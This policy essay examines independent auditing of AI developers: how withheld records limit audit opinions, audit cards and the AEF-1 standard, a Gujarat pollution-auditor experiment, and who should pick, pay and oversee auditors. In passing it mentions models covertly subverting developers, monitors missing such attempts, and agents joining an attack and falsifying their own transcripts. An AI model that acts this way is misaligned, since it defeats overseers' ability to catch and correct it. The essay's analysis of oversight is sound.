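Suppose a developer makes the narrow claim that in March its staff reviewed at least 90% of serious alerts within 24 hours. Of the 1,000 alerts that month, the developer withholds the records of 60 because they contain customers' data. The auditor finds that staff reviewed 910 of the other 940 on time. Even if staff reviewed none of the 60 on time, the true figure would be 91%, so the auditor can give a clean opinion on the claim without seeing the missing records.

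Now suppose the developer withholds 100 records, and staff reviewed 870 of the other 900 on time. The true figure could be anywhere from 87% to 97%, so the gap is material. In general, if there were N alerts, the developer withheld m of them, and the auditor confirmed k timely reviews, the true share lies between k/N and (k + m)/N. (The auditor must get N from somewhere other than the records it received, or the developer could shrink the gap by not mentioning it.)

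The auditor's conclusion should depend on where the 100 records come from. If they all concern one product for hospitals, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, saying that staff met the standard for every other product and that it doesn't know whether they did for the hospital product. If the developer picked the records from all over the company, the auditor can't isolate the gap with an exception, so it should decline to say whether the claim is true.

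The auditor should still publish the range. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts may not give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because it might falsely reassure readers. I don't expect this rule to suit AI audits, because often nobody else can tell the public anything.

One of the four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research is assessing, as listed by thezvi, is the broad claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. A single attempt would disprove the claim, so almost any missing evidence is material. The gap is also likely to be pervasive, because an attempt could turn up in any team's logs and is most likely to have escaped notice where monitoring was weakest. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour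 they flagged, but the flagged behaviour excludes any attempts the monitors missed.

An auditor in this position would have to decline to give an opinion on the whole claim and report a narrower one. Suppose it read a random sample of 10,000 internal sessions and found no attempts at subversion. It could then be 95% confident that attempts occurred in fewer than about 3 sessions in 10,000. If the company ran 10 million sessions that month, there could still have been almost 3,000 attempts, and more if the auditor sometimes failed to recognise one. The auditor could usefully report that it found no attempts in its sample, but this evidence would fall far short of showing that the models have not attempted subversion.

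If the auditor had found one clear attempt, even from a poor sample, it could have reported the attempt with confidence. Audits on restrictive terms are therefore much better at showing that a problem exists than that none does.

### Audit cards and AEF-1

Readers can apply this test themselves only if the audit report describes the conditions the auditors worked under. Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary of those conditions, covering who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. They found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

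The terms Transluce published for its six-week pilot at OpenAI are detailed enough to fill in most of a card in advance. The last column below shows how each term affects the conclusions.

| Subject | Transluce's terms | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | An unpaid nonprofit; OpenAI approves the embedded staff | Readers need to know if OpenAI rejected anyone, and why |
| Scope | OpenAI's own alignment tests, which it runs after training | No finding on whether OpenAI acts on the results |
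| Methods | Review of selected tests, plus some of Transluce's own | Tests that OpenAI did not select could be worse |
| Access | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning and many old transcripts | Findings may not apply to other models |
| Integrity | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions | The public may see a conclusion without its evidence |
| Review | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings | The committee can check for omissions, but the public can't |

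The ban on publishing results about internal-only models affects most of the rows, since Transluce will examine at least one such model. If the internal model behaved worst, the public report could be accurate about every model it mentioned and still give readers the wrong impression.

An audit card describes the terms of an audit, whatever they are, while AEF-1 sets minimum terms. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, to which METR's staff contributed. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded in December 2025, publishes the standard. Evaluators who share a minimum can refuse worse terms without each having to make the full case for refusing, and a developer looking for a more compliant evaluator will find fewer of them.

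An audit can meet a minimum standard and still be weak. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early use of the AEF-1 standard, but companies could leave the pilot behind that report without public disclosure. A report that mentions AEF-1 should also list which of its conditions the developer met and describe what happened where the developer fell short.

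### Was the Hugging Face investigation independent?

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation argued online that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI had limited the questions, could remove non-public information from the report, and could decline to invite the investigators next time. Some credited the investigators with doing what they could and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Mother Jones made a similar argument about OpenAI's November assessments, objecting that in a truly independent investigation, the company would not have the final say on much of what outsiders investigate.

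METR and Redwood thought the investigation set "a strong precedent". OpenAI had given them access while its own inquiry was still under way, its staff had made time for them in an unusually busy period, and it had shared more data when they asked. METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions on the questions in scope.

But the same report contains some of the best evidence for the critics. The investigators admitted that their fear of deterring other developers, and METR's need for good relationships with companies, had affected their judgement calls, including those on redactions. METR had made a similar admission in May about its four-company pilot. A commenter on METR's summary of that report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

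METR deserves credit for the admissions, which most organisations in its position would have kept to themselves. They also mix METR's interest in being invited back with the public's interest in developers continuing to admit outsiders after things go wrong. An auditor who sincerely cares about the public interest can still soften the same sentence that a self-interested auditor would.

Pressure to please OpenAI would mostly soften the report, so it isn't a reason to doubt every finding equally. It can't explain why the investigators reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack, or that some had falsified their own transcripts. It could explain a mild adjective or a missing criticism. The lack of findings about OpenAI's safeguards is not evidence that they were adequate, whether or not the investigators felt pressure, because the safeguards were out of scope.

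METR's claim that its findings are sound is compatible with the critics' claim that OpenAI controlled too much for the report to clear the company of anything. The two sides disagree more directly about the precedent, and the terms that followed give the critics some support. OpenAI acknowledged in November that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI's priorities in September had included checking whether its teams followed the conditions of their safety cases, the structured arguments that a given activity is safe enough. But thezvi points out that none of the four November assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

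### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

METR's admissions show that dependence affected its work, but not how much. The best measurement of how dependence can affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

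Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
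- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the real figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

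Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The design makes it hard to argue that the honest auditors happened to get cleaner factories. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A reformer who copied only the central pool might get much less than the full effect.

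### What carries over to AI

Many auditors in Gujarat invented results, but nobody has accused METR or Redwood of doing so, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how much better AI audits could be. METR also takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious incentive to misreport in the Indian system. But the experiment undermines one common defence of voluntary audits, that the auditors are honest, because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed.

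The most important difference is probably that the law required factories in Gujarat to have an audit. An honest auditor there risked losing a client, but the factory could not avoid inspection altogether. An AI auditor who offends a developer may lose access that nobody else will then get. Paying METR from a central pool would not fix this, because METR already gets its money elsewhere and depends on developers for access.

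Making audits compulsory would only partly solve this problem. As MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, developers will commission the Illinois audits themselves, which is roughly the system that failed in Gujarat. Auditors who want to be hired again the following year will have a reason to please the developer.

Assigning auditors at random would be difficult because the field is so small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people. METR had 21 to 50 of them and Apollo perhaps 15 to 20. These groups also specialise, so a lottery could send SecureBio, which studies biological risks, to investigate an escaped hacking agent, where its independence would be of limited help. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could also disqualify many of the people who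 understand the systems, since some used to work for the developers.

A lottery could still choose among the two or three groups qualified for a particular job, but it would be simpler to keep the specialists and borrow the repeat measurements used in pollution audits. After METR finished an investigation, a second team could re-examine 50 randomly chosen transcripts without knowing how METR had classified them, and publish how often the two teams agreed. An agent's intentions are harder to measure than pollution, so the two teams would sometimes disagree even if both were honest. The developer would have to promise the second team access before anyone knew the findings.

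### The open letter's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, soon after the developers promised to host embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and other organisations that would benefit from better terms. The signatories ask for independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees.

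Of the letter's conditions, the one on access is the furthest from OpenAI's practice. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The letter also calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but OpenAI must approve in advance which staff Apollo can talk to freely.

On independence, the letter rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings, but not a flat fee. Gujarat's experience suggests that this is too weak. An auditor paid a flat fee may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Elsewhere, the letter partly addresses this by calling for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report.

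Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, shows how hard it can be to distinguish independent assessment from contract work. It studies the inner workings of models, and the main audience for its assessment is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which may be a sign of its independence. But readers of its assessment should still know about the talks, and the letter's general rule on disclosing conflicts seems to cover them.

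The letter recommends that developers use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has four, but it gave them mostly different jobs, so they may have few findings to disagree about. Two teams studying the same training run separately would be a better check.

The condition on retaliation mentions lawsuits and loss of funding but omits the easiest form of retaliation, which is never inviting the evaluator back. A developer could promise that a named evaluator would return for the next two assessments, or that somebody else would decide whether to rehire it, though it could hardly promise to renew every contract.

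### Who should appoint, pay and check the auditors?

The letter leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. A regulator or an independent board could instead choose from a list of qualified groups. The developer could object to someone with a real conflict of interest or a poor security record, but would have to give a reason. This would do more than any disclosure rule to weaken the link between writing a mild report and being invited back. But the board could become political or know too little to choose well.

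Who pays for the audit is a separate problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive funders because they lose money if an audit misses a danger, though they might care little about disasters too large for any policy to cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work. A pool would also have to include computing power, which OpenAI supplied free for the Hugging Face investigation.

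Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. That board inspects accounting firms by reviewing a selection of their audits, and it can fine a firm or bar it from the work. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick many of the riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the finding shows how much can go wrong even in an old profession with detailed standards.

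Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could quickly pay for a lot of testing. But if the developers also ran it, the dependence on them would only shift from each auditor to the body supervising all the auditors. Government supervision, or a majority of outsiders on its board, would matter more than its technical standards.

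Disputes over redactions can be handled by a smaller institution than a new regulator. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to leave out of the public version when disclosure could cause harm. The report would still record the auditor's conclusion and any material disagreement. This seems easier to set up than a regulator, and it would address one of the points where METR says relationships affected its judgement.

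### Would strict terms drive developers away?

The main practical objection to all these conditions is that developers can refuse them. A company might admit no auditors if doing so means giving up control of the scope, the staff interviews and the report. No developer appears to have said this publicly. OpenAI gave its critics a milder reply, that embedded assessments have no standards yet. According to NPR, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, also defended the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. METR has expressed the worry about driving developers away more clearly.

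It is reasonable to worry that strict terms could leave the public knowing less, especially about incidents that outsiders don't know about. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack, so OpenAI had to explain it, and an outside investigation helped. A developer that discovered a similar incident entirely inside its own systems could keep quiet, and some companies would if calling in METR meant a harsh public report that METR alone controlled.

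The objection is weaker for regular audits. Anthropic accepted broader access and gave up its veto over METR's reports, which makes it harder for a competitor to claim that such terms are impossible. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked its assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, so ending them would do it some political damage. It was also facing a lawsuit from California over its safety culture. OpenAI therefore needs credible auditors more than it did a year earlier, and they can ask for better terms.

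An auditor can accept weak terms and give a weaker opinion. The investigators' first draft on Hugging Face was close to a disclaimer, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back to look at more data. A developer that wants a clean opinion then has a reason to provide the evidence for one, even if no law requires it. This works only if auditors are willing to disclaim an opinion and readers notice when they do, because a developer gains nothing by offering better terms if the press reports every audit as a pass.
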